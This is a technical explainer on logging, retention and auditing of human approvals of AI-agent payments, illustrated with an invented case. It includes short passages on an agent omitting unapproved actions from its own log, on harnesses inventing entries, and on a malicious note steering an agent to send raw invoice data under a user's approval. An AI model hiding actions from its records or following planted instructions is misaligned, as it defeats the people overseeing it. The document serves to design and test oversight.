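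*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough for compliance in high-risk work shared by people and AI, because they leave out delegation and the exercise of oversight. Recording these is good engineering practice, but the wording of Article 12 doesn't require it. Zhao makes the narrower point that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim about an agent. An organisation could therefore comply with it and still be unable to show who approved a payment or whether the approval amounted to real oversight.

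*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the four articles, which now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I systems. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). Older guidance, including the Help Net Security article, gives the previous deadline of August 2026 for Annex III systems. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin to apply is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

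### Logging standards in progress

One reason for the postponement was that the technical standards were late. Two of them concern logging in AI systems. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard, and prEN 18229-1 is a European one that builds on it and ties it to the Act.

Neither standard was final as of the latest available report. Voting on the draft of the international standard, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), closed on 10 February 2026. Smith (2026) reported in June, in *Two standards, one architecture*, that it had reached the final-draft stage. The European draft has been open for comments from national standards bodies since 28 May 2026. The catalogue entry for CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives a forecast publication date of 30 May 2027, about six months before the Annex III duties begin. In July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization*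 (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authority, still listed both standards as under development. It also listed human oversight as a separate part, prEN 18229-3.

Following the European standard will be voluntary. Once the EU cites it in its Official Journal, a system that conforms to it will be presumed to meet the requirements of the Act that the standard covers.

The draft is already useful for setting retention periods. If a system could cause irreversible harm, the provider must keep its logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. "Harm" here means damage to health or interference with fundamental rights, so a lost supplier payment wouldn't normally count. The reasoning still applies to payments, because a log deleted before anyone notices a problem can't be used to investigate it.

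The draft's definition of an "event" includes an expected change that doesn't happen, which would cover a request that expires unanswered. Its definition of "integrity" includes completeness, so a hash chain alone would not establish integrity in the draft's sense.

### Two older regimes that specify an audit trail

Regulators in other fields have long had much more specific rules. 21 CFR Part 11, a 1997 regulation of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), covers electronic records that the agency's other rules require, such as manufacturing records for medicines. It requires secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails of operators' entries and actions that create, change or delete records. A change must not hide what the record contained before.

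Part 11 also comes close to defining an approval record. A signed record must show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as "review" or "approval". The signature must be linked to its record so that nobody can copy it to another one by ordinary means. For apr-204, the argument digest in the "approved" event provides this link. The FDA announced in 2003 that it would use discretion in enforcing Part 11's audit-trail requirement, but the rules that require the underlying records still apply.

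SEC Rule 17a-4 tells US broker-dealers, firms that trade securities, how to preserve their business records. It requires three or six years for most of them, with the first two years in an easily accessible place. Firms that kept records electronically used to need storage that could not be rewritten or erased. Since an amendment that the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2022, they can choose an audit trail instead. The trail must include:

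- every modification and deletion of a record or any part of it
- the date and time of each creation, modification and deletion
- the identity of the person who did it, where applicable
- whatever else is needed to keep the record authentic and re-create the original

The alternative lets a firm keep its records in an ordinary database that staff can edit, provided the system preserves every earlier version. It does not make personal data easier to erase, because a system that can re-create a deleted record still has the data.

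| | EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | 21 CFR Part 11 | SEC Rule 17a-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | High-risk AI systems | Electronic records under FDA rules | Records of US broker-dealers |
| Person who decided | Only the verifiers in remote biometric identification | Name, time and meaning of each signature | Whoever created, changed or deleted a record, where applicable |
| Earlier versions | Not mentioned | Must remain visible | Unalterable storage, or an audit trail that can re-create them |
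| Retention | At least six months | At least as long as the underlying record | Three or six years for most records |

Most companies with an approval gate aren't subject to any of the three. Part 11 is the best model for them because it ties a named person's decision to one record and requires the audit trail to be kept as long as the record it covers.

### When someone asks for erasure

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask an organisation to erase their personal data. It also forbids keeping that data in identifiable form for longer than the purpose of holding it requires. Both rules conflict with an append-only store, where a retention lock can block deletion for years and removing an entry breaks the hash chain.

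Most of the personal data in apr-204 is about Dana Reyes: her name, how she logged in, her spending limit, and how long she had the page open. The supplier's details are not personal data because it is a limited company, although those of a self-employed supplier would be. If Dana leaves in 2028 and asks for erasure, the company can refuse for as long as it needs the record to meet a legal obligation or defend a claim. It must rely on one of these grounds, because the GDPR has no exception for append-only logs.

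Free text is a bigger risk. An approver might write "paying early because the owner is in hospital" in the reason field, and an email agent's arguments could contain anything. The builder has three ways to keep personal data erasable without breaking the chain.

The first method is to keep the data in the restricted store suggested earlier for email bodies. The log entry contains only a random reference and a digest. To erase the data, the company deletes the stored record and its backups. This method is the simplest and suits long free text best.

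The second is to encrypt each person's data with a separate key. The gate encrypts the sensitive fields before it sends the event, and the chain covers the encrypted text. When the company destroys the key, every copy of those fields becomes unreadable, including copies in locked files, and the chain still verifies. But if a forgotten backup of the key survives, the fields can still be read. Anyone who can delete a key can also destroy evidence without breaking the chain, so deleting a key should require two people and create its own entry.

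The GDPR doesn't state whether destroying a key counts as erasure. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, described such measures in its 2018 guidance on blockchains as a way to get closer to the effects of erasure.

The third is a keyed hash, which mixes a secret key into the calculation:

tag = HMAC(key, value)

HMAC is a standard way of using a key and a hash function to turn a value into a tag. The same value and key always give the same tag, so a reader can see that two entries concern the same customer without learning who it is. Nobody can recover the value from the tag alone, so HMAC is unsuitable for anything an investigator will need to read.

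| Method | What remains in the log after erasure | Good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate store | A random reference and a digest | Free text, attachments | Backups and exported copies need deleting too |
| One encryption key per person | Unreadable text | Fields that must stay with the entry | A surviving key undoes erasure; a lost key destroys evidence |
| Keyed hash | A tag | Matching entries about the same person | Nobody can read the value; a key holder can test guesses |

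### Why a plain hash doesn't hide a phone number

Some designs replace a phone number with its SHA-256 hash and treat the number as gone. But an outsider can recover it by guessing, just as they could a payment amount. There are only ten billion ten-digit numbers, and a short program can try them all:

```python
from hashlib import sha256

for n in range(10**10):
    guess = f"{n:010d}"
    if sha256(guess.encode()).hexdigest() == stored_hash:
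        print(guess)
        break
```

Faster software can make ten million guesses a second on an ordinary laptop, which covers the whole range in about 17 minutes. A modern graphics card can do it in seconds. The same attack works on dates of birth, national identity numbers, and email addresses that appear in a leaked list.

Adding a random value, called a salt, to the phone number before hashing helps little if the company stores the salt beside the hash, because an attacker can include it in each guess. A keyed hash prevents this attack as long as the key stays secret. Once the company destroys the key, nobody can test guesses.

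The digest that links a log entry to a separate store has the same weakness. If the store contained only a phone number, the log would still hold a plain hash that anyone could reverse after the number was deleted. The company should instead use a keyed hash, with a new random key for each record, and store the key with the data so that one deletion removes both.

The choice of key for argument digests affects the queries that look for broken links. With a separate key for each request, the company could erase one request completely, but two requests for the same payment would have different digests, so the search for duplicates would miss them. A single company-wide key keeps that search working, but the company can't destroy it to erase just one person's data. The log already contains the full arguments for apr-204, so a plain digest does no extra harm there.

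### Secrets in arguments

Because a retention lock also preserves mistakes, the gate has to remove secrets before it writes the entry. Searching for text that looks like a password is unreliable, so it is safer to list the fields each tool's log entry may contain and drop everything else.

Secrets also appear inside permitted fields. For example, an agent asking to copy a database might include a connection address such as `postgres://backup:PASSWORD@db.example/orders`. The gate should require the agent to use a named reference instead, such as `secret:backup-login`, and insert the real password only when it sends the call. The log, the approver's screen and the digest then contain only the reference, and the approval remains valid if someone changes the password before the call is sent. Values that determine what the call does, such as a bank account number or the database's address, should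 still appear in full.

When a secret does end up in the log, the company should first revoke it and issue a new one. That takes minutes and makes the logged copy useless. The company should then check who has read the entry, which is possible only if the log service records reads.

### Who may read the trail

An approval trail shows who can release how much money, which suppliers the company pays and how carefully each approver reads. Read access should follow from the job:

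| Reader | Access |
|---|---|
| Dana Reyes | Her own decisions and what the console showed her |
| Incident investigator | All events for the requests under investigation |
| Auditor | All events for the period under audit, read-only |
| Supplier | The entries about its own payment, on request |
| Approval gate | The decision on the request it is about to execute |
| Invoice-agent | None |

Surapani and colleagues argue that people who delegate authority to an agent should be able to see how it used that authority and contest the result, which supports Dana Reyes's access. The GDPR also entitles people to a copy of their personal data, which for her would include the times in the "shown" and "approved" events.

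Invoice-agent needs only the outcome of its own request, which it can get from the gate. If it could read the whole log, it could work out who approves requests fastest, and an attacker who planted instructions in an invoice could use it to extract suppliers' account numbers.

Managers may want to use the trail for another purpose, such as ranking approvers by speed. Reusing the records this way raises a data-protection problem, and a ranking would also encourage people to click faster. The company should write down the permitted uses before anyone asks for a new one.

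Each time someone reads an entry, the log service should record who read it, when, which request it concerned and why (a case number is enough). Bulk exports need an entry too, because the copy leaves the company's controls. Reads made directly from storage can bypass the log service, so the storage system has to record them as well. AWS's activity log, for example, doesn't record reads of individual stored files unless the customer turns this on. These read records belong in a separate log so that searching the audit trail doesn't add entries to it.

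### A retention schedule for apr-204

The periods below are invented, like the case. In this example, the company's financial year ends on 31 December and it must keep payment records for seven years after that. The right period depends on the country. In England, a party generally has six years to sue for breach of contract. Seven years would be too short in Germany, where companies must keep invoices for eight.

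| Part of the record | Keep until | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Requested", "approved", "executed" and "outcome" events | 31 December 2033 | They document a payment and would be evidence in a dispute |
| "Shown" event | 31 December 2033 | The approval can't be judged without what Dana Reyes saw |
| "Resumed" event | 31 December 2033 | It identifies the software that sent the payment |
| Dana Reyes's reason and the agent's claim, in a separate store | 31 December 2033, or earlier after a valid erasure request | She may need them to defend her decision, but free text can contain unexpected personal data |
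| Sign-in record for c-902 | 31 December 2033 | It is independent evidence that she opened the session |
| Debugging traces of s-311 and s-340 | 9 November 2027 | They can show where the account number came from, but they contain whole documents |
| Saved run state | 9 December 2026 | It is needed only to recover from a failed payment |
| Log heads held by the audit firm | 31 December 2034 | They must outlast the entries they protect |
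| Records of who read the entries | Two years after each reading | They help to trace a leak, but they are also data about staff |

The record given earlier has the reason and the agent's claim in the log itself. Moving them to a separate store would replace them in the events with a reference and a keyed digest.

The company keeps traces for a year because the supplier's complaint came in March. With a 90-day limit, a common choice for debugging data, it would have deleted Monday's trace on 7 February, before anyone knew there was a problem. If invoice-agent were a high-risk system, the retention periods for events and traces would also meet the six-month minimum.

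Everything in the hash chain has the same retention period. If the "shown" event were deleted after one year and its neighbours after seven, a reader couldn't tell the gap from tampering. Data that needs a shorter retention period should therefore be stored outside the chain from the start.

At the end of 2033, the company can delete all the entries from 2026. It keeps the hash of the last deleted entry as the starting value for the rest of the chain, and the audit firm confirms that this value matches the log head it received at the end of 2026. If a dispute over apr-204 is still open, someone has to extend the lock on its entries before the lock expires. With a plain hash chain, no one can verify those entries without the others, so the company also has to keep the rest of the 2026 log until the dispute ends, unless it built a Merkle tree and saved the proofs for apr-204.

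## Testing whether the trail supports a claim

Suppose the invented company tells its customers that a person approves every payment its agent makes, and an auditor wants to check this for November. The auditor can't test the claim as written because it doesn't specify a period, whether a standing approval counts, or which records could prove it wrong.

### Writing the claim down first

Zhao calls a claim about an agent auditable if it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records required and who writes each one, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The auditor must also be able to obtain the records. "Our agent is safe" is not auditable because it specifies none of these things. Zhao adapted the conditions from ISAE 3000, an international standard under which auditors check, before accepting a job, whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence is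 available.

For the invented company, the completed worksheet might look like this:

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim as stated | A person approves every payment |
| Policy and version | payments-policy-12: a signed-in person whose limit covers the amount approves the amount, currency and payee account before the payment and within 72 hours of the request. Batch approvals count; standing approvals don't |
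| Actions and period | Every payment that invoice-agent made, 1 to 30 November 2026 |
| Records and writers | List of payments (the payment gateway); approval events (the approval gate, which the IT department runs); spending limits (the finance department) |
| Decision rule | One payment that breaks the policy contradicts the claim; support requires a matching approval for every payment under invoice-agent's login on the gateway's list, except any that the records show someone else made |

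The company should settle all of this before anyone reads the log. Someone who has already seen the results could narrow the scope to exclude payments that undercut the claim, or decide that standing approvals count after all.

### Three verdicts

For a claim that every action in scope met a policy, Zhao allows three verdicts:

- **Contradicted:** the records establish that at least one authenticated action in scope broke the policy. If the violation is an absence, such as a missing approval, the record that should contain it must be complete for the relevant period.
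- **Supported:** there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope, and each action conforms.
- **Undecidable:** neither of these applies. The auditor then names the record that is missing.

Zhao illustrates them with the agent that emailed an attachment to a press address. Policy P-7 requires a signed-in person to approve a grant naming the recipient and the attachment's hash before the email goes out. The claim covers every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026. The agent keeps its own log, the authorisation server logs the grants, and the mail gateway logs deliveries.

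| State | What the auditor has | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | Only the agent's configuration, which includes an approval step and allows email to any domain | Claim undecidable, because a configuration doesn't record emails |
| B | For email tx-19, all three logs agree on the recipient and the attachment | This email conforms; the other March emails still need matching |
| C | For tx-23, a confirmation in the chat interface and a delivery, but no grant in a complete grant log | Claim contradicted |
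| D | For tx-31, no grant reference in the agent's log, and the server's log for that hour is lost | Undecidable for this email |
| E | The agent's signed log verifies and lists three emails, but the gateway lists four | Undecidable for the fourth email |

States C, D and E all involve an email without a visible grant, but only C contradicts the claim. In D, the grant might have been in the lost hour of the log, so reporting a violation would be an error. Zhao treats the lost log as a separate record-keeping fault. In E, a person could also have used the account that sent the fourth email, so nobody has established that the agent sent it. A gateway that recorded which program sent each email would help show whether the agent did.

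### Why the agent's own log can't support the claim

Suppose invoice-agent's log lists two payments for November, both approved, and the claim is that every November payment was approved. The log would be identical whether those were the only payments or the agent made another without approval and left it out. Any method that reads only the log must therefore reach the same verdict either way. The only safe verdict is "undecidable", because "supported" would be wrong if there was a hidden payment and "contradicted" would be wrong if there wasn't.

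Signatures and hash chains can't reveal the omission, but the gateway's list can, because it would have three payments instead of two. Zhao proves a similar result for approvals, that no sound method can return "supported" if the policy requires a person to approve the amount and the independent records omit it.

The proofs rest on these assumptions:

- The agent and the team that runs it may omit actions from their records but never record an action that didn't happen.
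- Independent writers, such as the gateway, are outside that team's control and accurately record what passes through them.
- The team can't alter or forge the independent records.
- An approval recorded for a signed-in account came from the account's owner.

Each of Zhao's conditions can fail in practice. A harness can invent entries, as Dai and colleagues demonstrated, and a thief with Dana Reyes's unlocked laptop can approve a payment under that name. In the invented company, the approval gate counts as independent only because the IT department runs it instead of the payments team. Even meeting all the conditions doesn't guarantee a correct verdict, because an agent that can pay through another provider never appears on the gateway's list.

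Zhao didn't test the method or run an agent, and the email records were written for teaching. The reasoning is sound under its assumptions, but we don't know how often auditors would reach the right verdict using the method.

Independent checking also seems to be rare, at least in published designs. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public papers and documents about agents. Monitoring traces were clearly visible in 37, but only four clearly showed a validator independent of the agent. Some developers may have controls they haven't described publicly.

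### A month of payments

The figures for November are invented. The gateway lists 412 payments under invoice-agent's login, and the auditor matches each one to an approval.

| Result of the match | Payments | Verdict | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval with the same amount, currency and account | 409 | These payments conform | Read a random sample of the records |
| Approval with different arguments | 2 | Claim contradicted | Ask the gateway to recall the money, and find out where the values changed |
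| No approval | 1 | Claim contradicted if the agent made the payment; otherwise undecidable or out of scope | Find out who or what used the login |

The two mismatches are apr-209, which was approved for 6,400 dollars but paid as 64,000, and apr-266, which was approved for 7,900 dollars but paid as 7,900 euros on 24 November. Before reporting them, the auditor checks that no other approval covers the values actually paid. The payment without an approval is the one for 12,900 dollars that the reconciliation found on 9 November. If only the gate can use invoice-agent's login, this payment also contradicts the claim. If employees can use it too, the auditor is in the same position as in state E.

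A single exception contradicts the claim that a person approves every payment, even though 99.3% of payments conform. The company could accurately state that in November a person approved the amount, currency and account for 409 of the 412 payments made with the agent's login.

Suppose a log administrator with the bypass permission accidentally deletes all approval records from Monday 9 November, which governance mode allows. Of the 409 conforming payments, the 21 that relied on approvals from that day, including apr-204, become undecidable. So do apr-209 and the 12,900-dollar payment, because the lost records might have included approvals that covered them. This leaves 388 conforming payments, 23 undecidable ones, and apr-266.

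The claim is still contradicted, because apr-266 is unaffected. Approvals expire after 72 hours at most, so nothing approved on 9 November could have covered a payment on 24 November. Without apr-266, the verdict on the whole claim would be "undecidable".

The auditor should also look for another copy of the lost records, such as the table the company loads each morning to search for broken links. If the entries in that copy lead to the log heads that the audit firm received, the auditor can rely on them as much as on the originals.

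### Planting faults in a copy

The quickest test is to give the records for apr-204 to someone who didn't build the system and ask them the supplier's five questions. Any question they can't answer points to a missing field or a broken link.

A drill tests the checks themselves. Zhao proposes planting known violations in a set of records, then deleting fields or whole records and re-signing the shortened log. The company could do this with November's data:

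1. Someone outside the team makes two copies of the log and the gateway's list, and corrects the known discrepancies in both.
2. They plant faults in one copy, leave the other unchanged, and keep a sealed list of what they did.
3. They recompute the hash chain in the altered copy. Otherwise the broken chain gives away every edit, and the drill tests nothing else.
4. The reviewers run their usual checks on both copies without knowing which one has the faults.
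5. The person who planted the faults compares the findings with the sealed list.

The drill should never use the live log, because a planted entry could remain there for seven years. The invented results below show why each type of fault needs its own count.

| Planted fault | Planted | Found | Reason for the misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval deleted | 10 | 10 | None |
| Approved amount changed | 10 | 10 | None |
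| Text of the "shown" event changed | 10 | 3 | Nobody compared the log head with the audit firm's copy |
| Second payment made under one approval | 10 | 6 | The matching program used some approvals twice |

The reviewers found 29 of 40 faults (72.5%) overall, but did much worse when checking what the approver saw. They also flagged 5 of the 412 payments in the unchanged copy, a false-alarm rate of 1.2%, and took 3 hours and 20 minutes. The false-alarm rate matters because a team can find every fault by flagging everything, and the time matters because a team is unlikely to repeat a check each month if it takes a week.

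Another round should remove a day of approvals, so that the correct answer for some payments is "undecidable". Zhao would count those answers separately, along with any false "contradicted" verdicts.

Small drills leave a lot of uncertainty. Even if a drill finds all 10 planted faults, the long-run miss rate for such faults could still be about a quarter, at 95% confidence.

### Reading a random sample

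Software can compare the amounts and accounts in all 412 payments. A person has to read the records to judge whether the console's text was misleading or the approver's reason makes sense, and reading every record may take too long. The reviewer can instead read a random sample and estimate an upper limit on how common such faults are.

If 1% of records were faulty, each randomly chosen record would have a 99% chance of being sound. The auditor needs a sample so large that a run of sound records would be unlikely:

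0.99^n ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.07

The answer rounds up to 299. If the auditor finds no faults in 299 random records, they can rule out a fault rate of 1% or more at 95% confidence. Process Excellence Network's *Pocket Stats, part 3* gives the same number for pass-fail tests in quality control.

The formula assumes a large population, such as a year of payments. For a single month with 412 payments, 185 records are enough because the sample covers much of the total. If one of the 299 records is faulty, the auditor can rule out only rates above about 1.6%. Drawing more records until the result looks better would invalidate the calculation. A plan that allows one fault needs 473 records, and the auditor has to choose it before sampling.

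A program should draw the sample from the gateway's list, because a sample drawn from the company's log would leave out any payment missing from that log. Even then, a sample with no faults can't support a claim about every payment. If exactly one of the 412 payments were faulty, a sample of 299 would miss it 27% of the time.

The calculation also assumes that the reader notices every fault. In the study by Dai and colleagues, people identified only 37% of altered records. At that detection rate, finding no faults in 299 records would rule out only fault rates of about 2.7% or more.

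Readers may not agree on what counts as a fault. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers rated the risk of 125 agent actions and agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The company should write down examples of faults beforehand and have two people read part of the sample independently.

### How often people approve without checking

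Even if the trail supports the claim, it shows only that people approved the payments, not that they understood them. Studies from 2026 suggest that people often approve requests with little understanding of them.

Users of the coding agent Claude Code accept 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Most of these prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that users are careless. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval.

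Anthropic's experiment is stronger evidence because the right answer was known. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Of 1,053 paid testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Anthropic also published the results to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

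People without a software background make similar mistakes. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), participants supervised a simulated agent for a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. Those who decided on each action separately approved 96 of the 238 actions that exceeded the request, or 40.3%.

Reducing the number of prompts didn't solve the problem. Another group in Yan's study set rules in advance and saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but 148 of the unrequested actions went ahead. Participants approved 133 of these when prompted, and all of those would look like valid human approvals in an audit trail. The other 15 ran automatically under the participants' own rules. The groups differed in several ways, so the smaller number of prompts may not explain the result.

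What an approval screen shows may considerably affect the decision. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers one of four approval screens and collected 960 decisions. Half of the requests were unsafe.

| Approval screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
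| Exact arguments added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| User's original restriction and full event log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The study was exploratory, and the difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. The overall pattern suggests that better information helps, but even with the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

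Hossain and colleagues also describe a failure that matching arguments can't detect. A user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A malicious note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file and ask permission to send that file to the auditor. If the user approves, the recipient and file in the approval match those in the email, but the email still breaks the user's instruction. Someone reviewing the trail could find the violation only if it recorded where the file's contents came from.

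In other cases, nobody looks at the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents' handling of files, and user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information to judge the action (some reports fall into both groups). For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` doesn't show what the script does.

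### What decision times and rejection rates can indicate

AWS recommends recording when the system notified a reviewer and when they responded, then looking for signs of fatigue. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft by Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), proposes using such data to classify agents. One category is for agents whose every material action is approved by a person. An agent qualifies only if its reviewers take time over approvals and sometimes edit or reject the proposed actions. If the log shows that reviewers consistently accept by reflex, the agent is classified as one that works by itself and asks for help when uncertain, regardless of how its owner configured it.

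This is a sensible way to treat a bank's claims about oversight, but the measurements need careful interpretation. Dana Reyes had the page for apr-204 open for 3 minutes and 40 seconds, though she may have been on the phone. A very short time can also mislead, because the approver might have studied the request elsewhere first. A longer review isn't always better either. In Hossain and colleagues' study, people with the full event log took longer than those with the consequence screen and approved more unsafe requests.

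Rejection rates have a similar problem, because a low rate could mean that the approver is careless or that the agent rarely makes mistakes. If 1% of invoice-agent's requests are wrong in a month with 412 requests, a perfect approver rejects about four and someone who clicks without looking rejects none. People also have good reasons to say yes. The software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) were more willing to grant permission when the action matched what they had asked the agent to do.

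Changes over time are more useful than a single figure. If an approver's median time falls from 90 seconds to 5 while the requests stay equally complex, someone should find out why. Turning the figures into targets would be a mistake, because a minimum decision time would lead approvers to leave the page open, and a rejection quota would delay legitimate payments.

The better test is to give approvers requests known to be wrong. Hsu and colleagues suggest periodically inserting harmless but materially incorrect proposals, intercepting them before they run, and measuring how many the approvers catch. For invoice-agent, a planted request might change one digit of a supplier's account number. The gate would block the payment whatever the approver decided, and the audit firm would keep a list of planted requests so nobody later mistook one for fraud or counted it among the month's real approvals.

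Twelve planted requests a year would be manageable, but even if Dana Reyes caught all twelve, her true miss rate could be as high as 22% at 95% confidence. Planting many more would add to the fatigue that the test is meant to measure. *Oversight Has a Capacity* argues that a system that sends a reviewer five hundred requests a day can be less safe than one that sends five, because a tired reviewer may approve the one malicious request in the five hundred. The company can get a larger sample by combining the results for all its approvers, but the combined rate won't show whether a particular approver reads the requests.
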